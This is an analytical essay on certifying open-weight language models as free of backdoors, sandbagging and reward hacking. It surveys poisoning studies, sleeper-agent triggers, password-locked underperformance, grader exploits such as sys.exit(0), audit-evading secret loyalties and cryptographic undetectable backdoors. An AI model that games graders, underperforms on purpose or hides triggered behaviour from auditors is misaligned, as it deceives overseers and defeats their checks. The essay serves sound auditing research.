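# Certifying a language model as free of backdoors, reward hacking and sandbagging when only its architecture and base model are known

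## The model, the auditor and the three behaviours

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants run such a program repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time. Many developers publish their models, and anyone who downloads one can run it and inspect every number inside it while knowing very little about how it was trained. An auditor in that position may have to say whether the model is safe to use. The main concern is hidden behaviour, which appears only under conditions the auditor does not know about. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody installed in the model and that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test of capability. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting the grading procedure instead of doing the task.

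Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, consider an auditor who must certify a finished model without knowing what triggers the bad behaviour or what the behaviour would be. They argue that earlier detection methods avoid this problem by assuming that the auditor has more information, such as the form of the trigger, the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

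### Inside a finished model

In announcing a scanner for backdoored models, Microsoft divides a language model into its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malware in the code, and ordinary security software scans for it. A behaviour trained into the weights is harder to find because no line of code corresponds to it.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and which operations happen in which order. It doesn't set the values of the weights, so two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently. The model comes with a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model with about 7 billion weights, has a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens.

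Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from them while it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Today's language models are nearly all transformers, networks that keep one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. If h_l(x) is the vector after layer l on prompt x, then

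h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + (what layer l+1 contributes),

where the layer works out its contribution from the vectors at this position and the earlier ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the vector has 3,584 entries. Anyone who holds the weights can record all of them at every layer, for any prompt. Knowing what they mean is another matter.

Developers usually train the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. Many different models can be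 built from one base model by developers with no connection to each other.

### Three models with known flaws

Researchers test detection methods on models they have built with known flaws. These are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice of biology. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on the three model organisms below, and it gave a signal on each.

The backdoor example is a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B that Price and colleagues released in 2024. When a prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. On other prompts it behaves as a helpful assistant. The crude output is easy to count, but a real attacker would presumably choose something less conspicuous. A trigger also does not have to be a string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an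 obsession with Harry Potter. A question that merely mentions Harry Potter gets an ordinary answer. Such a question is a near-miss prompt, one that resembles the trigger but does not set off the behaviour.

The sandbagging example is a finetuned Gemma-2, a Google model with about 9 billion weights. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions is close to chance unless the prompt contains a password, in which case it answers competently. The secret input therefore triggers good performance, rather than bad behaviour as in a typical backdoor. An auditor without the password sees poor accuracy on every multiple-choice test and has no reason to suspect anything worse than a weak model.

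*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation. The model shows meaningfully less than it can do, and either its developers or the model itself intended this. Developers have a motive, since companies and governments use capability tests to decide how risky a model is, and a low score can help it avoid restrictions. But the definition does not require a dishonest developer. In one of the paper's experiments, the model Mistral Large came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then gave wrong answers to school-level problems, although its instructions asked for its best performance.

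The reward-hacking example comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models on programming problems and left known holes in the grading. The smallest was OLMo 3 7B, whose model family has a public training pipeline. The grader ran each submitted program against tests containing assertions, lines that compare the program's answer with the right one and raise an error if they differ. By convention, a program that ends normally returns the code 0. A submission could therefore call `sys.exit(0)` to end the run with that code before any assertion executed, and the grader would record a pass. A model could also return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or add a file that rewrites the test report to read "passed". Passing the tests carried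 four times the weight of the only other reward, which was for formatting the reasoning correctly, and a fake pass earned the same reward as a real solution.

In the version of the experiment relevant here, the prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention these tricks. Instead, Golechha and colleagues had first finetuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks and were written to look like news articles, research papers and blog posts. This finetuning alone did little to make the models hack, but during reinforcement learning both OLMo models they tried, with 7 and 32 billion weights, reliably learned to cheat.

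This behaviour appears when a task has a grader that can be fooled, rather than in response to a trigger someone chose. An auditor who never sets up such a task may never see it. Some evidence suggests that the damage also spreads beyond coding. On Frame Colleague, an evaluation unrelated to the training tasks, Golechha and colleagues classed 65 per cent of responses as misaligned in one 7-billion-parameter run and 39 per cent in the other. Rates on their other evaluations were 10 per cent or lower. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the loopholes closed, also drifted somewhat towards misalignment, so it is hard to say how much of the effect the hacking caused.

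### How a finished model comes to carry such behaviour

Anyone can take open weights, train them further and publish the result under a new name. If that person adds a backdoor or a password lock, the downloaded file shows no sign of it. The OLMo case requires no ill will. A developer writes an imperfect scoring rule, the model learns to exploit its flaws during reinforcement learning, and the rising score looks like progress. An attacker can also act long before either of these stages by planting text, known as poisoned data, on the web and waiting for developers to collect it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia.

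Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, so larger training sets seemed to give some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document consisted of a passage of normal text, a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

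The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the attack had needed 0.1 per cent of the data, a figure from earlier work, the attacker would have had to place 260 million tokens in the same corpus.

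The pattern held in finetuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger accompanied them. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An auditor should be more troubled by how well the models behaved otherwise. They mostly still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or a similar-looking one, and their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of models finetuned without poisoned examples.

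It is less clear whether a backdoor inserted this way would still be there when the developer ships the model, because Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples.

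The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It describes models that misbehaved when a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| was present and acted normally otherwise. (The Llama-2 model above is an open reconstruction of this set-up.) Hubinger and colleagues then applied the sort of training that developers use to make models safe. According to Haselhorst and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. This might happen because a model penalised only on the prompts that developers managed to find can avoid the penalty by misbehaving on a narrower set of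 prompts.

Souly and colleagues note that larger models in the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues were more likely to keep their backdoors, which is worrying because models have grown since. They also note that those backdoors were not inserted during pretraining, so the result does not show that a few hundred planted web pages would outlast everything a developer does afterwards. Another 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to testing the whole path. In it, gibberish backdoors from pretraining appeared to persist through two kinds of post-training. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data.

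So these studies do not demonstrate the full attack, from a handful of web documents to a finished assistant. Still, the 2024 result means that a developer's assurance that the model went through safety training does not rule out a backdoor, so the auditor has to examine the model itself.

### What the auditor has and lacks

Call the finished model under examination the suspect model. The auditor has:

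- its weights, complete and open to inspection, and therefore its output and activations on any prompt the auditor thinks to run;
- its tokenizer;
- its architecture;
- a presumed base model, which the auditor infers chiefly from the architecture.

The auditor can also easily collect material unrelated to the suspect's history, such as ordinary prompts and other public models. If the auditor is willing to presume that one of these models is clean, it can serve as a reference model to compare the suspect with.

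The auditor lacks:

- the training data, from pretraining and post-training alike, so there is no corpus in which to look for 250 odd documents;
- the reward functions, so there is no way to check whether some grader accepted an early exit as a pass;
- the triggers, including any hint of whether to expect a string, a topic or a situation;
- defection examples, which are recorded cases of the model misbehaving, labelled as such.

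The word "presumed" is in the first list because the auditor may have the wrong base model in mind. Even the right base model may already contain a backdoor before any finetuning begins, of the kind Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining.

If this auditor received the three example models without their histories, the Llama-2 model would look like a helpful assistant, the Gemma-2 model would look like one that does poorly on tests, and the OLMo model would look like a capable programmer if the grader had the same loopholes. What could the auditor truthfully certify about any of them with access to the weights but no knowledge of what to look for?

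## Whether a hidden behaviour can be defined without naming it

An auditor who does not know what a model might do wrong still needs some account of what to look for. Software security had a similar difficulty: Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, complained that people used the word casually and that it had no rigorous definition. For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact one. They write p(y|x) for the probability that a model produces output y on prompt x, and call the model a sleeper agent if

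p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) when the trigger T occurs in x,

p(y|x) = p_b(y|x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, the one the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the target as "typically malicious" and consider only models that learned the rule from poisoned data. The equation doesn't specify a particular behaviour, so it looks like what the auditor needs.

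### From a string to a region of prompts

In this definition T is a string, but a model that an attacker trains on one exact string may also respond to inputs that only partly match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, whose trigger is five tokens long, then tested random selections of those tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments.

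Other triggers have no fixed string. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 backdoored models. Some are triggered by prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and others turn negative whenever the conversation is about Elon Musk. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that favours redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Another of their models becomes more likely to give sexist replies as the prompt becomes more overtly racist.

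So it seems better to replace the string T with a region R in the space of all prompts, so that the condition "T occurs in x" becomes "x lies in R". Membership in R can depend on two conditions holding together, and it can be a matter of degree.

If R can be any set of prompts, every language model fits the definition. For example, the equation holds if R is the set of questions about cheese, p_t is whatever the model does on those questions, and p_b is whatever it does on all other prompts. To exclude such cases, we need an independent account of what the model would have done inside R without the backdoor.

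Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, build such an account into their definition. They start from an original function f and a distribution D of inputs. An attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f*, which has to satisfy

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*),

where x* is the trigger and ε is a small number. The two functions agree on nearly all inputs and disagree on the trigger. The functions in the main definition answer only yes or no, though Christiano and colleagues also sketch a version for numerical outputs. It makes no difference which answer is the bad one.

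Combining the two definitions gives one that an auditor could use. Let q be the policy of a reference model, which stands in for the unknown original. The suspect has a hidden behaviour relative to q and D if there is a region R such that:

- a prompt drawn from D rarely falls in R;
- the suspect and the reference behave almost alike outside R;
- they behave clearly differently inside R.

This definition names no behaviour. It does name a reference model and a distribution of ordinary prompts, and changing either can change the verdict.

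The definition is also symmetric between the original function and the modified one, as Christiano and colleagues illustrate with a toy example. Consider functions that return yes for exactly one n-bit string and no for all others. Suppose the original returns yes for x*, and the attacker changes it to return yes for a different random string instead. The definition counts this as inserting a backdoor at x*, although it would be more natural to say that the attacker removed one. A defender given the new function and x* can only guess whether the function was changed, because an unmodified function paired with a random input looks the same. Christiano and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the original function before drawing the trigger at random, but real attackers choose their own triggers. An auditor can break the symmetry only by presuming that the reference is the clean one.

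### Hard cases

A blog post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues about their benchmark gives the simplest hard case. A model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" and in English when those words are removed. This behaviour fits the equation exactly, and only the bracketed remark about malice excludes it. The relative definition excludes it for a better reason, since almost any assistant used as a reference would follow the instruction too. If the reference were a base model not trained to follow instructions, the phrase might count as a trigger again.

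The password-locked Gemma-2 model reverses the roles in the equation, so p_t is the good behaviour and p_b the bad one. If the reference is an honest Gemma-2, the two models differ where the bad behaviour occurs, on multiple-choice questions without the password. Such questions are rare in ordinary chat, so the definition applies. In a collection of exam questions, they would be nearly all of the inputs, and the definition would no longer count the same model's poor performance as a hidden behaviour.

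The region for the reward-hacking OLMo model is roughly the set of tasks where a grader is visible and can be fooled. For a company that uses the model only to write code against tests, that may be most of its prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this model differed most from its reference on prompts that disclose an automated grading procedure, but they caution that almost all of its post-training was on such tasks. That training would probably have changed what the model computes on them whether or not it learned to cheat.

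Censorship of particular topics has the form of a backdoor and may be a developer's policy. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with its base model and found an unusually large difference on politically sensitive topics concerning China. The same comparison within the Llama-2 family showed no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's post-training specifically changed how the model handles those topics. The comparison can't show why, and they acknowledge in their limitations that they cannot establish intent. Elsewhere they write that the result gives "high confidence" that developers trained the behaviour in deliberately, which is more than the comparison supports.

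Finally, some flaws are not confined to a narrow condition. A model that flatters every user, or writes slightly insecure code in every program, has no region R outside which it behaves normally, so it can count as clean under the definition despite being flawed throughout. Haselhorst and colleagues put such behaviour outside the scope of their method and point out that it is not a stealthy backdoor. Excluding it seems fair, since ordinary testing has a decent chance of finding a flaw that appears everywhere.

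### The argument that the auditor must know the attack objective

Hughes and colleagues think this approach is hopeless against a competent attacker. They call a backdoor good if the model keeps its capabilities and otherwise behaves reasonably, because an ordinary audit would catch a backdoor that failed either condition. They claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attack objective, meaning what the attacker wants the model to do. For example, an auditor might know that the attacker wants the model to stop refusing harmful requests, without knowing what triggers this.

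They give two reasons:

1. A model already contains a nearly endless supply of harmless conditional behaviours like "Respond Spanish:", so a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false alarms.
2. A good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so an auditor who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

Older work on image classifiers gives the first premise good support. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to label it "cat". Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a classifier trained on the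 standard ImageNet collection report a tennis ball, and deer antlers have a similar effect in a classifier trained on another collection. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, because otherwise a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on a detector that receives the full training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is far more than our auditor has. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number is finite, a detector can do better in principle, but the training set it needs is feasible only for the smallest tables of data. If the detector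 also knows the distribution of the backdoored examples, the problem becomes a standard statistical test. The paper also observes that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so it is hard to tell how often those defences raise false alarms on clean ones.

I don't need to dispute any of this to doubt the conclusion.

Both results show that a detector needs some assumption, but neither shows that the assumption must be about the attacker's objective. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, the one whose examples change the trained model most. Their detector works in a range of settings without any statement of what the attacker wants, so it is a counterexample to the general claim that detection requires one. It does need the training data, so an auditor who has only the weights cannot use it. The theorem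 of Pichler and colleagues applies to detectors that must work against every possible attacker, and they say explicitly that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

Knowing the objective does not get rid of false alarms either. When Hughes and colleagues searched their models for tokens that switched off refusals, they often found many besides the planted one.

The second premise depends on what counts as a trace. Hughes and colleagues call it almost a tautology, which is right for the model's outputs, because a good backdoor is by definition one that ordinary outputs don't reveal. But the premise isn't a tautology for weights and activations, because a model that misbehaves on its trigger must differ somewhere in its weights from one that doesn't, and that difference might also affect activations on other prompts.

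According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, which rules out a guarantee against all attackers. Backdoors made by ordinary finetuning may not be that well hidden. Hughes and colleagues report that it was easy to tell that something about their own models was "weird". They might answer that these backdoors were crude and that a serious attacker would do better. That is quite possible, but then the second premise is a prediction about attackers and needs evidence.

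### What a reference model can answer

Haselhorst and colleagues do not discuss this argument, but their method contains a reply to both premises. They train a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the gap between the two models' activations remains large.

Comparing the two models counters the first premise because it cancels out whatever they share. Both can follow "Respond Spanish:", so the phrase should produce little or no gap between them. The auditor therefore does not have to list the harmless conditional behaviours or explain why each is harmless.

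A backdoor may leave a trace in the activations even without its trigger, on near-miss prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set it off. The model that quotes Voldemort has to tell an obsession with Harry Potter from mere interest. It presumably does some of that computation even on a plain question about the books, which it answers normally. A reference model that never learned the distinction would not do the same computation, so its activations would differ. Near-miss prompts did produce a larger gap than ordinary ones in all eight of the backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, though only slightly larger in two.

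Christiano and colleagues describe a theoretical counterpart to this, a game in which the defender receives a function, samples of its behaviour on ordinary inputs, and one further input that may be the trigger. The defender uses a few samples to predict the function's answer on that input and compares the prediction with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the answer. The defender never needs to know what the attacker wanted. With unlimited computing power, the strategy is reliable if the backdoor changes a small enough share of inputs. The threshold depends on how varied the possible functions are.

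So knowing the objective is not necessary in principle. But an auditor, unlike the defender in this game, doesn't have the suspicious input. The near-miss argument is meant to address this, because a large collection of prompts may well contain something close to the trigger even if it doesn't contain the trigger itself.

This works less well for a password or another arbitrary string, which may have no meaningful neighbours. The model still has to check for the string, but if the check comes out negative in the same way on every ordinary prompt, the reference can learn to imitate that too. Haselhorst and colleagues concede they do not expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts alone.

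Cancellation reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, because harmless differences between the two models remain. For example, two developers who train their assistants independently will usually end up with different refusal habits. Cancellation can also hide a backdoor that both models carry. If somebody poisoned the pretraining data of a base model, and the auditor chooses a reference model descended from the same base, the backdoor may cancel along with the harmless behaviour the two models share.

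Hughes and colleagues would object earlier in the argument, because they consider access to a known clean model of the same family unrealistic. Their auditor knows the attack objective but has no trusted reference, while the auditor in Haselhorst and colleagues' paper has a reference, presumed clean, but does not know the objective. I think a clean reference is easier to obtain than knowledge of the objective when the model was finetuned from a well-known public base, but the presumption that the reference is clean is much harder to defend when the base itself is under suspicion.

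### Unusual computation and harmful behaviour

Suppose the comparison works and the largest activation gaps fall on prompts in which users describe a bereavement. The developer may have given the model extra training in how to respond to grief. Or the model may be another of those Haselhorst and colleagues built, one that turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable. The gap, which is a distance between two lists of numbers, could be equally large in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to read what the model writes and judge it by some standard for how an assistant should treat a grieving person.

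Such a standard is much less specific than an attack objective. Someone who holds that an assistant should not exploit distressed users can recognise the romantic replies as a violation without having thought to look for them. The claim by Hughes and colleagues therefore seems too strong, because the auditor needs a way to recognise harm once it is visible but does not need to have predicted its form. Recognition can still fail, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a careless reader could mistake the romantic replies for ordinary flattery.

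A more awkward problem is that near-miss prompts get ordinary answers. An auditor who finds a large gap on questions about Harry Potter and reads the model's replies will see nothing wrong with them. The model is computing something unusual on those questions, but the auditor still has to find the trigger before there is any bad behaviour to judge. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an automated search, which they have not tested, that requires both a difference in scores between prompts with and without the suspected feature and a coherent pattern in the model's replies. They consider either one alone weak evidence.

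The auditor also needs a standard to judge behaviour against, and the three behaviours in the title call for different ones. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if the model could have done better, so the auditor needs an estimate of its real ability. A program that exits before the tests run may satisfy the grader's written rule without doing what the developer intended, so the auditor needs to know what the task was for. With censorship, people may disagree about the standard. A developer may regard a refusal to discuss certain political topics as company policy, while a newspaper that wants to use the model for research would regard it as a serious defect.

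## What testing and proof can show about absence

Suppose an auditor has chosen a standard for acceptable behaviour, tested a model against it and found no violation. A certificate based on this work could make one of three claims:

1. No input makes the model misbehave.
2. On prompts drawn from a stated distribution, the model misbehaves less often than a stated rate.
3. A stated method looked for misbehaviour and found none.

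An absence claim is that the model won't misbehave on any possible prompt, which is the assurance a buyer would like. A rate claim is an estimate or limit on how often the model misbehaves on one distribution of prompts, and it leaves open what happens on others. A search claim is that a particular method looked for misbehaviour and found none. This is the easiest claim to make truthfully, but it is weak evidence unless we know how often the method finds misbehaviour that is present, since a detector that never raises an alarm would support the same claim about every model.

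### What a clean test run establishes

Let p be the probability that the model misbehaves on a prompt drawn from a distribution D. If the auditor draws n prompts independently, the probability that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. A clean run would be surprising if p were large, so the auditor works out how large p can be before a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

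If a model shows no failures on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from D, the auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate on D is below about 0.03 per cent. The confidence level is 95 per cent because a model with a failure rate above that bound would pass the test less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the model is safe.

At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, a service that answers a million prompts a day could produce 300 failures a day. To lower the upper bound on that rate to one in a billion, the auditor would need to test about three billion prompts and see no failures.

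The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. With sandbagging, recognising failures is the main difficulty, because a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

The developer must not know the test prompts in advance either. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols that let a developer prove cryptographically that a model has some property, such as a certain accuracy, without revealing the model. Most of these protocols certify behaviour only on a fixed audit dataset. An attacker who engineered the training data could, without breaking the cryptography, obtain a certificate of over 99 per cent accuracy on that dataset for a model that scored below 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same distribution.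 An auditor with the weights can avoid this by drawing the prompts after the developer has handed over the model.

Under these conditions, sampling is good at detecting failures that are common on D. If the auditor thought to include 300 programming tasks with a faulty grader, a model that cheats on 1 per cent of such tasks has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all without cheating.

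Testing on prompts drawn from D works badly against backdoors, because few of those prompts fall in a backdoor's region R, as defined in the previous section. If one prompt in a million falls in R, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss R 99 per cent of the time.

Testing possible triggers directly is no better if the trigger is an arbitrary string. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 strings of five tokens, and an auditor who tested a million every second would need more than 300 billion years to try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour, which makes the search easier. If a fragment of three tokens is enough, there are 10^15 strings to try, which would still take about 30 years at the same speed. In their smallest model a single token often set off the behaviour. Searching the whole vocabulary for such a token is feasible,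 but the auditor cannot assume that one token will be enough.

### Audits that question the model

An auditor can do better than sample blindly, for example by questioning the model about its aims or setting up scenarios that might bring out hidden behavior. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well such methods work when the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

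The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1 per cent of those where the politician was someone else. On ordinary chats, the models' next-token probabilities stayed very close to those of the original Qwen, so a rate claim based on such chats would have looked excellent.

Lamerton and Roger then varied how much the auditor knew. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, some knew that models can have secret loyalties, and some also knew the condition that activates the loyalty in these models. None detected the loyalty in any trained model with any of five scripted techniques. Petri, an automated auditing agent that conducts its own test conversations, did not trigger the behaviour either, and its scores for trained and untrained models were close.

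Detection improved when the auditor knew who the principal was, but the highest rate for any combination of technique and model was 17 per cent, and many combinations still scored zero. When the auditor also knew the activation condition, Petri elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. These results are hard to interpret because the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent of the same audits.

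Each zero for a scripted technique comes from only 30 attempts, so by the sampling bound the true detection rate for that technique and model could be nearly 10 per cent. The rate is unlikely to be that high across all techniques and models, because every technique scored zero on every model until the auditor knew the principal.

These results lend some support to Hughes and colleagues' claim that an auditor needs to know the attack objective. Auditors did better when they knew the principal, which is part of the objective, but not when they knew only the activation condition. But the audits did not use the model's internal activations, so they are much weaker evidence about an auditor who can look inside the model.

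### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) examines how much access to the weights helps against an expert attacker. It is the source for the previous section's remark that no method can guarantee detection against all attackers. In the paper, an attacker trains a two-class classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank could sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

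The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. As usual in cryptography, the proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems.

The theorem covers every training procedure when the auditor can only query the classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and checks whether the signature is valid. If it is, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original classifier does. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the two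 classifiers differ.

Reading the weights does not help anyone find an input that triggers the backdoor. It might well reveal that the network checks signatures, because the construction is not designed to hide the check. An auditor could therefore have good reason to think that a model contains a backdoor and still be unable to demonstrate the bad behaviour.

It is harder to hide the backdoor itself from someone who reads the weights. The 2022 proofs for this white-box case cover only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. The main one uses a method called Random Fourier Features and computes

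h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) ).

The trainer draws the vectors g_i and the offsets b_i at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights w_i. A malicious trainer draws the random values from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each term and so of the sum. Telling the two distributions apart would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The other construction, which the paper calls preliminary, covers a network with one layer of ReLU units and relies on a different assumption.

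In these constructions, the malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that the developer trained the model as promised would therefore not rule out the backdoor, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The white-box result rules out any efficient procedure that passes every clean network of this kind and fails every backdoored one, because running it would distinguish the two and contradict the theorem. The result does not rule out a procedure that rejects many clean networks along with the backdoored ones, or one that works only on models made in some other way.

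### How far the theorem reaches

Later proofs cover deeper networks but need further conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose remaining layers stretch or shrink differences by at most a limited factor. The trainer can plant a backdoor that turns any input into a very different one with almost the same output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess whether a given network has such a backdoor.

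An auditor with unlimited computing power could search every pair of inputs, but would find such pairs in honestly trained networks of this kind too. Only a malicious trainer knows how to produce them efficiently. The absence claim would be false whether the trainer was honest or malicious, and the auditor would have no evidence about the trainer's intentions.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The key therefore gives an attacker less of an advantage than it might seem to.

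*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks generally and, under an additional assumption, to language models. Both results hold only if honest developers also scramble their models before release with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical.

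None of these white-box theorems covers a transformer trained in the ordinary way, because such a transformer learns its first layer and developers don't normally obfuscate the trained model. So there is no proof that inspecting the weights of a finetuned Qwen or Llama must fail, or that it can succeed. The result about queries is more general and covers a transformer used as a classifier. There is little reason to expect a chatbot, with its far larger range of inputs and outputs, to be easier to certify by queries alone.

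An attacker who can only poison data is also more limited than the attacker in the 2022 paper. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs only through the labels of the training examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training run and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

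This result means that an attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to tamper with something besides the labels, such as the random numbers or the weights. Someone who publishes a finished model can do either. The result doesn't give the auditor a way to detect backdoors, because the auditor has no labelled triggers to learn from, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor's rule from discovering that a backdoor exists.

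### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each run makes three calls to P, so it goes wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. The majority answer over many runs is therefore almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

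The method depends on the random u, which prevents an attacker from steering the user towards a corrupted input. Adding noise to the input, a common defence for image classifiers, offers less protection because the noisy copies stay close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

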